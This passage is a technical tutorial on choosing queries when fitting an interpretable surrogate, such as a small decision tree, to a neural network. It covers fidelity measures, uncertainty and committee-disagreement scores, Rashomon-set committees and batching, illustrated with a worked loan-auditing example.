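# Choosing queries by uncertainty and disagreement when fitting an interpretable surrogate to a neural network

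## The network as a source of labels, and what fidelity measures

An interpretable surrogate is a small model that imitates a larger one that people cannot easily read, in this case a trained neural network. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a linear formula with few terms. Analysts fit surrogates to learn what a network computes, to look for faults in it, or to explain its decisions to the people they affect. The practice goes back at least to the 1990s and TREPAN, an early method that grew a decision tree by querying a network. In engineering, the word instead means a fast emulator of a slow simulation, and the emulator may be as opaque as the simulation it replaces, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*.

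A trained network will label any input, so the analyst can choose which inputs to query, a freedom that ordinary model fitting does not offer. Lu and Ester (2019), in *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation*, call this the active-query property. The analyst could query inputs where the surrogate's prediction is least certain, or where several surrogates disagree. The analyst could also query near the network's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which its predicted class changes, or search directly for inputs on which the surrogate and network differ. Whether any of these strategies gives a better imitation than random querying depends heavily on how "better" is defined.

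Suppose a lender has trained a network on 10,000 past loan applications, each with 20 columns, including income, debt, age and years in the current job. The network returns a probability of default, and the lender rejects any applicant whose probability is above one half. An auditor wants to imitate the network with a decision tree of depth four, which asks at most four yes-or-no questions about any applicant, each about a single column. Such a tree has at most 15 questions and 16 leaves.

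The tree is the surrogate. A query is one input that the auditor sends to the network to get its answer, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries. The auditor can pick queries from a pool, a fixed set of candidate inputs such as 50,000 applications from other years. The auditor can also invent applicants, which is called query synthesis. Freund, Seung and colleagues called synthesis the constructive paradigm and observed that most earlier work on query learning had used it. Lu and Ester's algorithm combines the two approaches by generating a pool of artificial inputs and then picking one of them to query.

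### Fidelity depends on a distribution

Write $f$ for the network, $g$ for the surrogate and $D$ for a distribution over inputs. Fidelity is the probability that the two agree on an input drawn from $D$:

$$\text{Fid}_D(g) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,g(x) = f(x)\,]$$

For numerical outputs, analysts usually report $R^2$ instead, the share of the variance in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces.

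A fidelity figure can't be interpreted without knowing the distribution $D$ on which it was measured. Suppose the auditor's tree disagrees with the network on every applicant who earns less than 10,000 a year and agrees on everyone else. If 2% of real applicants earn less than that, fidelity on real applicants is 98%. If the auditor tests the same tree and network on artificial applicants with incomes spread evenly from 0 to 50,000, fidelity is 80%.

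Real measurements show the same effect. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used 1,112 queries to copy a small network trained on census data. The copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of held-out census records but on only 94.32% of inputs drawn uniformly from the input space, so it disagreed about three times as often on the uniform inputs. With 11,125 queries both figures rose above 99.9%, but the copy was itself a network of the same form, and more queries would not bring a small tree that close to the original.

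Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define fidelity over a distribution of inputs that depends on what the copy is for. The data distribution suits a copy meant to repeat the network's mistakes on ordinary data, while slightly altered data suits one used to construct inputs that fool the network. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists fidelity measured over whole datasets, over the neighbourhood of one input, and over artificial neighbourhoods. Two papers that both report 95% fidelity may therefore have measured quite different things.

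Even when $D$ is specified, high fidelity can be easy to achieve. If the lender's network approves 95% of applicants, a tree that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95% but explains nothing about refusals. Some researchers therefore report fidelity separately for each class when the classes are this unbalanced.

Accuracy is a different quantity: agreement with the true labels. Take 100 applicants, 90 of whom the network classifies correctly.

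- Tree A gives the network's answer on all 100: fidelity 100%, accuracy 90%.
- Tree B gives the true outcome for all 100: fidelity 90%, accuracy 100%.

Tree B would be the better lending tool, but it describes the network less faithfully. Craven and Shavlik report a milder case in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, where the task was to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. Their network was right on 90.6% of test examples and the extracted tree on 87.6%, yet the two agreed on only 85.7%. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the tree alone was wrong on about 8.7% of examples and the network alone on about 5.7%. Someone who compared only the two accuracies would have overestimated how closely the tree imitated the network.

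A surrogate can also reproduce most of a network's behaviour but lose the accuracy that made the network better than a simpler model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate matched the network with an $R^2$ of 0.92, but its $R^2$ against the true costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a plain linear regression on the original data.

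### Three sources of fitting data

The auditor can get data to fit the tree in three ways. The easiest is to relabel the training set. The auditor takes the lender's 10,000 applications, replaces the recorded outcomes with the network's answers, and runs an ordinary tree-learning program. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about explanations, builds its global surrogate trees this way. The method needs access to the training inputs and can't produce more examples than they contain. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that this is a particular problem for trees, because each question divides the data and the lower questions rest on fewer examples. In the auditor's tree, the eight questions on the lowest level would have 1,250 applications each on average, and some would have far fewer.

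Random querying removes that ceiling. The auditor draws inputs from a fixed distribution, without looking at earlier answers, until the budget runs out. But a suitable distribution is hard to choose. Lu and Ester tried generating candidate inputs uniformly for their own algorithm. This did not work well, and they thought the reason was probably that the inputs did not resemble real data. Estimating the data distribution first and sampling from the estimate improved the results only slightly.

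In active querying, the auditor chooses each query or batch based on the network's answers so far. In a typical round, the auditor fits a tree to those answers, scores candidate inputs (for instance, by how uncertain the tree is about them), sends the best-scoring ones to the network, and refits the tree.

Lu and Ester argue that the relabelled training set is a poor basis because it may not show where the network's decision boundary runs. That may well be true, but it supports adding more data as much as it supports choosing the data. If the auditor adds 5,000 active queries to the 10,000 relabelled applications and fidelity rises, the extra 5,000 answers might account for the whole gain. To isolate the effect of choosing, the auditor has to compare this result with the result of adding 5,000 random queries instead. Those should come from a sensible distribution, because active querying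 can easily beat uniform noise.

### How a network differs from a human labeller

Much of the research on active querying assumes that people supply the labels and that their time is the scarce resource. A network answers in a fraction of a second, and with fixed weights it gives the same answer every time. Repeating a query therefore adds no information, whereas an analyst using human labellers may have to repeat queries to average out errors. The network's answers also count as correct by definition, because the surrogate is meant to imitate the network. If the network misjudges an applicant, the surrogate should misjudge the applicant too.

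A network may also return more than a label. Refusal probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both give the label "refuse", but 0.51 places the applicant close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues found that their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries when a service returned only labels as when it returned probabilities. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) reports that, for copies fitted to artificial inputs, replacing labels with a signed distance to the decision boundary helped at small and medium budgets. These gains come from more informative answers, so a comparison of querying rules has to give every rule the same kind of answer.

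Eric Baum devised an algorithm that learns a network from examples and queries, and in 1992 he and Kevin Lang reported an attempt to use it to recognise handwritten digits, with people answering the queries. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), a typical query was something like a random-looking blur midway between a "5" and a "7". People gave very inconsistent answers, and the attempt failed. In Baum and Lang's earlier work, *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, another network had supplied the answers, and the method had learned functions far more complicated than those for which Baum had a proof.

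A network therefore gives consistent answers, but some of them may not matter. Suppose the auditor's program invents a 19-year-old applicant who has held the same job for 30 years. The network will still return an answer, say 0.37, and the auditor can't tell from it that no such person exists. If the tree then uses one of its 15 questions to match that answer, it has one fewer for real applicants.

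Angluin and colleagues studied a labeller who may reply "I don't know", and in one version of their model the learner may give such inputs any label. A network labels every input, so the auditor has to decide which inputs matter by choosing $D$. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a similar compromise in which the surrogate must match the original model exactly, but only in plausible regions of the input space, such as those near real data.

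### Why a small tree falls short

A surrogate is misspecified when its form cannot reproduce the network exactly, however many queries it receives. Small surrogates nearly always are.

This is a matter of size and shape, since an exact tree exists for a large family of networks. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Each unit is therefore either off or on, and the network is a linear function within any region of inputs that share the same pattern of off and on units. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that a tree with a linear model in each leaf can reproduce any feedforward network of this kind on every input. But *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), which gives a procedure for building such a tree, notes that the tree's size grows exponentially with the network's. *Oblique Decision Trees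 from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that $M$ units in a special type of ReLU network are enough to encode a tree with $2^M$ leaves. Twenty such units can encode 1,048,576 leaves, far more than the 16 in the auditor's tree.

The tree is also limited because each of its questions tests only one column. If the network in effect refuses applicants whose debt exceeds 40% of their income, its boundary is a slanted line in the plane of debt and income. The tree can only approximate that line with a staircase, and a staircase built from four questions is coarse.

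Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained several kinds of model on records of stroke patients and fitted a 42-term surrogate to each model's predictions for the training patients. On later patients, these surrogates reached a mean $R^2$ of 0.988 for logistic regressions and 0.925 for neural networks. A language model that could query the networks wrote surrogates that were usually much longer, but it raised the mean for neural networks only to 0.941. A network that has learned something simple is easier to imitate, but an analyst who wants a readable surrogate usually has to give up some fidelity. Some methods set this trade-off explicitly; Lu and Ester's default setting, for example, accepts an extra rule only if it adds at least one percentage point of fidelity.

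However many queries the auditor makes, they can therefore do no better than the best tree of depth four, whose fidelity is still below 1. Which tree is best also depends on $D$.

### When a query limit is real

An auditor who works inside the lending firm can query the network almost without limit, because a small network for tabular data can label a million rows in seconds on an ordinary computer. Random querying is then a strong alternative to choosing queries carefully. The auditor can draw more rows, and soon the form of the tree limits fidelity more than the number of labels does. Choosing queries carefully is most likely to help when labels are scarce.

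Price alone seldom makes labels scarce. In 2016, according to Tramèr and colleagues, Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so 10,000 queries at that price would have cost $5. Slow responses are a more serious obstacle. In an example from Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation*, a request to an image-generating model takes ten seconds and costs $0.0012. Ten thousand such requests would cost $12 but take almost 28 hours if sent one after another.

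Hosted services may also limit how often users can query a network, which can favour some ways of querying over others. TabPFN, made by Prior Labs, is a large pretrained network for tabular data. Prior Labs' *Rate limits* gives a default limit of 60 prediction requests a minute and 1,500 an hour for each user. One request can hold many inputs, so the limit barely affects random querying, which can send all its inputs at once. It restricts an active method that waits for each answer before choosing the next query much more, because each query needs its own request.

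Sending queries in batches also reduces the charges. Prior Labs' *API metering* gives the number of tokens (the service's unit of computation) for version 2 of the model as the training rows plus the rows to predict, multiplied by the number of columns and the number of model passes, which is eight by default. With the lender's 10,000 training rows and 20 columns, a single query uses about 1.6 million tokens, while a batch of 10,000 queries uses 3.2 million. The default daily allowance of 50 million tokens would cover 31 queries sent singly, or 150,000 sent in batches of 10,000. Charges rise less steeply for large tables in newer versions, though Prior Labs still sets a minimum of 10,000 tokens per operation. These charges don't apply to people who run a TabPFN model on their own machine, which the company also makes possible.

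Liu and Yang note that a commercial clinical model is often available only through an interface that returns predictions. An outside auditor then has no training inputs to relabel, and privacy may prevent an inside auditor from sending patient records to another company's server. In their study, the language model received no patient records, so it could only query with inputs it synthesized itself.

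Fidelity can be measured without covering the input space, whose size is the last reason people give for a limit. Dividing each of the lender's 20 columns into ten bands gives $10^{20}$ combinations, too many for any budget to cover. But if the true fidelity is 90%, 10,000 random draws from $D$ will usually estimate it to within 0.6 of a percentage point, however many columns there are. Those draws are also queries and should count toward the budget. The size of the space is a problem when the auditor cares about something rare. A group that makes up one in 100,000 applicants will appear about once in 100,000 random draws, and a well-aimed query might find it much sooner. But getting that group right adds at most 0.001 of a percentage point to fidelity on ordinary applicants, so an auditor who cares about it needs a $D$ that gives it more weight.

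## Scoring queries by surrogate uncertainty and committee disagreement

The simplest rules for choosing queries use only surrogates. They favour applicants for whom the auditor's tree gives an uncertain prediction, or for whom several trees fitted to the same answers give different predictions.

### The querying loop

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, gave uncertainty sampling its name and set it out as a short loop. For the lender's network and a pool of 50,000 applications, it runs as follows:

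1. Query a small seed set, say 100 applications drawn at random.
2. Fit a tree to all the answers so far.
3. Score every application in the pool that the network has not yet labelled.
4. Send the highest-scoring application, or a batch of them, to the network.
5. Refit the tree with the new answers and return to step 3.
6. Stop when the budget runs out or the tree reaches a target fidelity.

Random querying can use the same loop. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design* (Nguyen and Nghiem, 2026) sets out, line by line, a random and an active procedure for choosing control settings to try on a simulated building. The two differ only in the step that picks the next input. An auditor comparing random and active querying should likewise use the same seed set, tree program and number of answers for both.

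The seed set matters most when one answer is rare. Lewis and Gale sorted news headlines by topic, and their rarest topic made up 0.07% of the headlines. They started each run from three headlines on the topic. When those three were unrepresentative, the loop took a long time to find more. If the lender's network refuses 5% of applicants, 100 random applications will contain about five refusals, which is few but enough to start with. For a rarer answer, the auditor could use the relabelled training set as the seed. In *Data Mining with Algorithmic Transparency*, Zhou, Alufaisan and Kantarcioglu (2018) fitted decision trees to opaque classifiers under a query limit and assumed that the analyst starts with one example of each class.

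Lewis and Gale left open the question of when to stop querying. The queried examples are not a random sample, so the tree's success on them does not estimate its success in general. Setting aside a labelled test set would solve this, but Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, points out that doing so defeats the purpose when people supply the labels. This is much less of a problem when a network supplies them. The auditor can use 1,000 random queries as a test set, never fit the tree to them, and estimate a fidelity of 90% to within about two percentage points after every round. Zhou and colleagues suggest stopping at either the query budget or a desired fidelity, and in their experiments they capped the queries at 10% of the size of the classifier's training set.

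### Three uncertainty scores

Suppose the surrogate assigns each class a probability, and write $p_1(x) \ge p_2(x) \ge \dots$ for those probabilities in descending order. Jukić gives the three usual rules:

- Least confidence queries the input with the smallest $p_1(x)$.
- Margin sampling queries the input with the smallest $p_1(x) - p_2(x)$.
- Entropy sampling queries the input with the largest $-\sum_k p_k(x) \log_2 p_k(x)$.

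With two classes, all three scores rank the candidates identically, because each depends only on how far the probability of refusal is from one half. An auditor of a network that only approves or refuses can therefore use any of them.

They can disagree once there are three classes. Suppose the lender's network could also refer an applicant to a manager, and the surrogate gives three candidates these probabilities:

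| Candidate | Approve | Refer | Refuse | Highest probability | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 1.44 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

Least confidence picks A, margin sampling picks B and entropy sampling picks C. B is a near tie between two classes, with the third almost ruled out. C has a clear favourite, but the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other two. Least confidence is most closely related to fidelity, since $1 - p_1(x)$ is the surrogate's estimated chance of disagreeing with the network on that input. Margin sampling suits an auditor who mainly wants to locate the boundaries between classes.

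All three rules rely on meaningful probabilities. Jukić warns that a model can lead to poor query choices if it is poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities do not match how often it is right, and that uncertain inputs are sometimes just outliers. Some surrogates don't produce probabilities. For a linear surrogate with a numerical output, analysts usually instead use the predictive variance, which depends on where the earlier queries lie.

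### What uncertainty means for a tree

A decision tree takes its probabilities from its leaves. If a leaf contains 50 answers and 30 of them are refusals, the tree assigns a refusal probability of 0.6 to every applicant who reaches that leaf.

Every applicant in a leaf therefore has the same score. With 50,000 applicants and 16 leaves, an average of 3,125 applicants tie in each leaf. The auditor can use the score to choose a leaf, but needs another rule to choose an applicant within it. If the auditor picks at random within the leaf, uncertainty sampling amounts to random querying with a different sampling rate in each leaf. It gives no preference to applicants near the edge of the leaf, where a slightly misplaced threshold would cause errors.

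Zhou and colleagues break such ties with a second score. Among the most uncertain candidates, they prefer one that is much closer to the typical member of one leaf than to the typical members of the other leaves. Querying such a candidate is unlikely to make the tree split again, so the tree stays small. This preference may have a drawback, because it steers queries away from the edges of leaves.

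Leaves with few answers cause a different problem. Suppose only one query has reached a leaf, and the network refused that applicant. The raw estimate is 1 out of 1, so the leaf has zero entropy and the loop will not query it again while any other leaf is mixed. A leaf with 50 refusals out of 50 gets the same score, though the auditor has far more evidence about it.

The usual correction, Laplace smoothing, adds one imaginary answer of each class. With $k$ refusals among $n$ answers, the estimate becomes

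$$\hat{p} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

A single refusal now gives 2/3 instead of 1. The effect on the entropy scores is large:

| Answers in the leaf | Raw estimate | Raw entropy (bits) | Smoothed estimate | Smoothed entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 refusal out of 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 50 refusals out of 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 30 refusals out of 50 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

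After smoothing, the barely tested leaf ranks just below the mixed one and well above the thoroughly tested one. Many tree programs also let the analyst set a minimum number of answers per leaf, which makes barely tested leaves less common.

### Building a committee

Smoothing accounts for the number of answers in a leaf but not for the possibility that the leaf is in the wrong place. Two trees that split on different columns may fit the first 100 answers equally well, yet neither tree's probabilities account for the other. Lewis and Gale acknowledged that a single classifier tends to underestimate the true uncertainty. A committee addresses this by comparing several surrogates.

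The idea of choosing queries by committee disagreement comes from *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992). The algorithm draws an even number of models at random from the version space, the set of all models that agree with every answer so far. It then looks for an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. Either answer eliminates a substantial part of the version space. As the committee grows, each query comes closer to cutting the space in half, which would yield one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give.

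A one-column case shows why this beats random querying. Suppose the auditor knows that the network refuses everyone below some income threshold, and the answers so far place the threshold between 20,000 and 24,000. Thresholds drawn at random from that range will split about evenly on an applicant who earns 22,000, and the answer will remove about half of the range. The auditor learns nothing from incomes outside the range, and an income picked at random between 0 and 50,000 has only an 8% chance of falling inside it. That chance shrinks as the range narrows. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that error can fall exponentially with the number of queries when the information gained per query stays above a fixed minimum.

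Seung and colleagues drew random inputs until the committee disagreed on one. This search takes longer as the models improve. If two members disagree on 1% of applicants, the auditor has to screen about 100 applicants for each query. The screening uses only the surrogates, so it takes computing time but no queries to the network.

The method assumes noise-free answers, a model that can match the target perfectly, and a practical way to draw models at random from the version space. Lewis and Gale thought all three assumptions were problematic for real tasks. A network with fixed weights gives noise-free answers, but a tree of depth four can't match it perfectly. So after enough queries, every such tree will contradict at least one answer, and the version space will be empty.

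Practical committees therefore consist of models that fit the answers well but imperfectly. Abe and Mamitsuka (1998) introduced two ways of building them, query-by-bagging and query-by-boosting, in *Query Learning Strategies using Boosting and Bagging*. According to *Active Learning via Ensembles*, which later implemented both methods, Abe and Mamitsuka introduced them because the ideal random draw is intractable.

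Bagging fits each member to a bootstrap resample of the answers. With 1,000 answers, the program draws 1,000 times with replacement, so each resample contains about 632 different answers. Members tend to disagree where the tree's prediction depends on a few answers that some resamples leave out. Boosting builds the members one after another. *Bagging, Boosting, and C4.5* (Quinlan, 1996) describes it as adjusting the weights of the training examples, so that answers that earlier members got wrong count more when later ones are fitted. When small trees imitate a complicated network, many of those answers will be ones that no small tree can fit.

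Dietterich (2000), citing Leo Breiman, notes in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* that both methods need a learning program whose output changes when the data change slightly. Tree programs usually meet this condition. A linear formula with few terms is often more stable, so a bagged committee of such formulas may consist of near copies. Dietterich also studied a third approach, which randomises the program's internal decisions, for instance by choosing at random among several good questions at each split.

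Random restarts work for models whose fitting begins from random values, such as small neural networks. They don't help with a standard tree program, which returns the same tree every time from the same answers. A committee can also mix model types, such as a tree, a rule set and a linear formula. Its members are then less likely to share a mistake, but more queries won't resolve all their disagreements. For example, if the network's boundary is a slanted line, a tree and a linear formula will disagree along it however many queries the auditor makes there.

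### Scoring disagreement

The simplest disagreement score is vote entropy. If $v_k(x)$ of the $C$ members vote for class $k$, then

$$H_{\text{vote}}(x) = -\sum_k \frac{v_k(x)}{C} \log_2 \frac{v_k(x)}{C}$$

*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick, 2025) credits vote entropy to Ido Dagan and Sean Engelson, who published it in 1995. With a committee of five, a 3 to 2 vote scores 0.97 bits, a 4 to 1 vote scores 0.72, and a unanimous vote scores zero.

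Votes discard the members' confidence. Suppose one member puts the probability of refusal at 0.51 and another puts it at 0.49. They vote differently, so the vote entropy is a full bit, yet they hardly disagree at all. Scores based on probabilities avoid this. Write $p_c(x)$ for member $c$'s probabilities, $\bar{p}(x)$ for the committee's average and $H$ for entropy. One score is the average divergence of the members from the committee mean, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

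$$I(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_c(x)\,\|\,\bar{p}(x)\big) = H\big(\bar{p}(x)\big) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} H\big(p_c(x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much the auditor should expect to learn from the network's answer about which member is right, if the right member is picked at random. Since the two sides are equal, a candidate's score is the same whether it is computed as divergence from the mean or as mutual information.

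Some two-member committees show what the subtraction does:

| Members' probabilities of refusal | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy of the members (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The average probability is one half in every row, so a rule that uses only the average ranks all four applicants equally. In the first row, both members are completely uncertain, but they agree. In the last row, both are certain but predict opposite outcomes, so the answer will show that one of them is wrong.

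Jukić describes a variant that instead averages the divergence between pairs of members. This average is infinite in the last row, because each member gives zero probability to the class to which the other gives probability one. Measuring each member's divergence from the committee's mean prediction avoids this, as does smoothing the probabilities in the leaves. When the network returns a number, the usual measure of disagreement is the variance of the members' predictions.

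### Committees of near-optimal trees

Bagging finds alternative trees by resampling the data, whereas recent work lists them exhaustively. In the 2025 paper, Nguyen and colleagues argue that random forests, which are bagged trees with extra randomness in their questions, include many poor trees whose disagreements are spurious. Their committee contains only trees that fit the answers almost as well as the best one, a collection statisticians call the Rashomon set.

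Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *REALITrees*, give a fuller version. They score a tree $h$ by its error on the answers plus a penalty for each leaf:

$$L(h) = \text{error}(h) + \lambda \cdot \text{leaves}(h)$$

The committee is every tree with $L(h) \le (1+\epsilon)\,L(h^*)$, where $h^*$ is the best tree. Suppose the auditor's best tree has an error of 8% and 16 leaves, and $\lambda$ is 0.001. Its score is 0.096, and with $\epsilon$ at 0.05 the cutoff is 0.1008. A tree with an error of 9% and 10 leaves scores 0.100 and is in the committee, while one with the same error and 12 leaves scores 0.102 and is excluded.

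Each member's vote then has a weight proportional to $\exp(-\beta L(h))$, so better trees count for more, and the loop queries the input with the highest weighted vote entropy. The committee's effective size is the exponential of the entropy of these weights, measured in nats. It is 100 for a hundred equally weighted trees and close to 1 when one tree has nearly all the weight. An auditor could use it to estimate how many competing descriptions of the network remain plausible.

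The two papers treat duplicate trees differently. Many trees contain the same questions in a different order and divide the applicants in the same pattern. Suppose eight of ten near-optimal trees share one pattern and the other two share another. For an applicant on whom the patterns disagree, counting all ten trees gives a vote of 8 to 2, with an entropy of 0.72 bits, while counting each pattern once gives 1 to 1 and 1 bit. The 2025 version keeps one tree for each pattern, on the grounds that duplicates exaggerate agreement. The 2026 version keeps them all, on the grounds that a pattern with many near-optimal trees has more support. However, the number of trees that can express a pattern depends partly on how many ways its questions can be ordered, which is unrelated to the network.

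Both papers mainly address noisy labels. In the 2026 experiments, the method's advantage grew with the noise until the noise became extreme. A network's answers contain no noise, so an auditor should not count on that part of the benefit.

### Mixed leaves and shared mistakes

When a network supplies the labels, a leaf is mixed because the network's decision boundary runs through it, or because the network uses a column that the tree has not split on along the path to that leaf. When people supply the labels, a leaf may be mixed because of labelling errors or ambiguous cases, but neither explanation applies to a network.

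Uncertainty sampling can keep choosing queries from a leaf without improving fidelity there. Suppose the network refuses 60% of the applicants in one leaf, a slanted line separates them from those it approves, and the auditor's tree has already used all four levels of questions. After ten queries the leaf might contain six refusals and four approvals, and after 1,000 it will contain about 600 and 400. The entropy is 0.97 bits in both cases, and smoothing makes almost no difference, so the leaf stays near the top of the ranking. Fidelity inside the leaf stays at 60% because the tree has to give everyone there the same answer. More queries could help only if the tree were allowed to grow, or if they led the program to choose different questions higher up.

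The extra queries can even do harm. If the leaf holds 5% of real applicants but receives half of the queries, a program that counts every answer equally will give errors in that leaf ten times their proper weight, and may use questions there that would be more useful elsewhere. The auditor can correct for this by weighting each answer in the leaf by 0.1 and each answer outside it by 1.9, which restores the proportions of the applicant distribution.

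Disagreement scores handle this leaf better. If every committee member estimates a refusal probability of about 0.6 there, they all vote to refuse, so vote entropy and mutual information are both close to zero and the loop queries elsewhere. With vote entropy, the loop can still get stuck on a leaf that the network divides almost evenly, because small differences between resamples keep changing the members' votes.

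But the members of a committee can also agree when they are all wrong. Suppose the network approves applicants under 25 who have large debts, because most such applicants in the training data had guarantors, and this group makes up 2% of applicants. If no tree in the committee has a split available for the group, every tree predicts refusal. The vote is then unanimous, so the loop may never query an applicant from the group.

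When the network is noiseless, the expected squared error of a numerical surrogate is the sum of a squared bias, which comes from the surrogate's form, and a variance, which comes from the particular answers the program saw. Committee disagreement estimates only the variance, so it can be small where the surrogate's error is large. Suppose five members predict default probabilities of 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 for an applicant whom the network puts at 0.90. The variance is 0.0002, while the squared error of their average is 0.36. Burbidge, Rowland and King (2007), in *Active Learning for Regression Based on Query by Committee*, describe the committee method as a variance-only strategy for this reason, and found that it performs worse when the model class is misspecified.

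In the 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment that comes close to the auditor's situation. They generated inputs with 20 yes-or-no columns and, in one setting, labelled them all by comparing a weighted sum of the columns with a threshold. The labels contained no noise, but a tree of at most five levels could only approximate the rule. Over 25 runs, every tree committee did worse than random querying, though the committees of near-optimal trees did less badly than the random forests. The near-optimal committees did well when three quarters of the labels came from a two-column pattern, which a small tree can express exactly. This is one artificial problem, but it shows that careful committee construction alone does not make up for a surrogate of the wrong form.

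Lewis and Gale observed that uncertainty sampling resembles training on misclassified examples, except that without labels, those examples have to be predicted from the classifier's own output. An auditor fitting surrogates to a network can query the network to check whether a surrogate misclassifies an example, and so does not have to rely on the surrogates' uncertainty alone.

### Batches and the cost of refitting

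Lewis and Gale considered one query per round ideal, since every choice then uses all the earlier answers. Larger batches require less refitting and suit hosted services that limit the number of requests, but the queries in a batch can be redundant. If the surrogate is a tree and the auditor takes the 100 highest-scoring applicants, all 100 may come from the same leaf. Many of them may also be nearly identical, and a network will usually give such applicants the same answer.

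Lewis and Gale queried four headlines per round, choosing the two with probabilities closest to 0.5 from above and the two closest from below. At most half of a batch could therefore be exact duplicates, unless all the candidates fell on one side of 0.5. For a tree, the auditor could cap the number of queries from each leaf.

A more general method is core-set selection, which spreads the batch over the pool. It looks for the set $S$ of $b$ candidates that minimises the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest member of $S$:

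$$\min_{|S|=b}\; \max_{x}\; \min_{s \in S} \lVert x - s \rVert$$

Choosing only for diversity ignores uncertainty, so Jukić recommends combining the two. The auditor might shortlist the 1,000 most uncertain applicants and pick 100 of them that lie far apart. With tabular data, the auditor has to rescale the columns before measuring distance. A difference of 1,000 in annual income is trivial and a difference of ten years in the same job is not, but the raw income difference is a hundred times larger. The choice of scale affects which applicants count as diverse.

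Refitting takes up a larger share of the total time when a network labels the queries than when people do. If the auditor makes 5,000 queries one at a time with a committee of five, the program has to fit 25,000 trees. At ten milliseconds each, that takes a little over four minutes, and the lender's network could label tens of millions of random applications in the same time. Batches of 100 reduce the number of fits to 250, which take 2.5 seconds. Listing every near-optimal tree after each answer takes far more computation than fitting one. When queries take almost no time, a fair comparison should give random querying the same computing time as well as the same number of queries.

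Lewis and Gale suggested saving time by using a faster model to choose the examples and a better one as the final classifier. Zhou and colleagues also separate the two roles, but for stability. In one of their methods, a support vector machine, which separates classes with a smooth boundary, picks the queries, and a decision tree then learns from the answers. A small change in the answers can rearrange a tree completely but usually moves the support vector machine's boundary only a little. But that boundary can follow a slanted line that the tree cannot, so some queries may go to details the tree cannot use.

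### Choosing the surrogate to show

An auditor can use a committee of trees to choose queries, but a committee is too complicated to give a loan officer as an explanation, so the auditor needs a single tree at the end. Five trees with 16 leaves each have 80 leaves in total, and the officer would have to follow an applicant through all five and count the votes.

The obvious choice is to fit a new tree to all the answers. In their 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues explicitly separate the "Selector" that chooses the queries from the "Predictor" tree that they evaluate. For a bagged committee, a new tree usually makes more sense than reusing a member, since each member is fitted to only about 63% of the answers. The fidelity that matters is then the new tree's, because that tree is the explanation people will read. It may match the network on 90% of applicants when a vote among five committee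 trees matches it on 94%.

Lewis and Gale found that the quality of their classifiers fluctuated from one round to the next, so the last tree is not necessarily the best. The auditor could keep the tree from every round and choose the one with the highest fidelity on the random test set. The chosen tree's score will be slightly too high, because the auditor picked it partly for happening to do well on those applicants. Scoring it again on a fresh set of random queries would give an unbiased estimate.

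Several trees in a committee of near-optimal trees may have almost the same fidelity but split on different columns. If debt and income are closely related in the pool, one tree might predict refusals mainly from debt and another mainly from income. The auditor can choose the shorter tree, or the one whose splits loan officers understand best. Readers should still see the alternatives, or at least learn how many there were, because showing only the debt-based tree would suggest that the network relies on debt, even though the income-based tree fits the network's answers almost equally well.

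## Searching for decision boundaries and for points where surrogate and network differ

When all the surrogates in a committee make the same mistake, comparing them with each other can't reveal it, but comparing them with the network's answers can. Several querying rules therefore use those answers to choose the next queries.

### Three different targets

Suppose the lender's network refuses everyone who earns less than 22,000 a year, while the auditor's surrogate tree refuses everyone who earns less than 20,000. These thresholds are the models' decision boundaries, and the models differ on every applicant who earns between them. If 3% of real applicants fall in that range, fidelity is 97%.

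Uncertainty sampling aims at the surrogate's boundary, and boundary search aims at the network's. Direct comparison aims at the region of disagreement, $\Delta = \{x : g(x) \neq f(x)\}$, which is the only one of the three that appears in the definition of fidelity:

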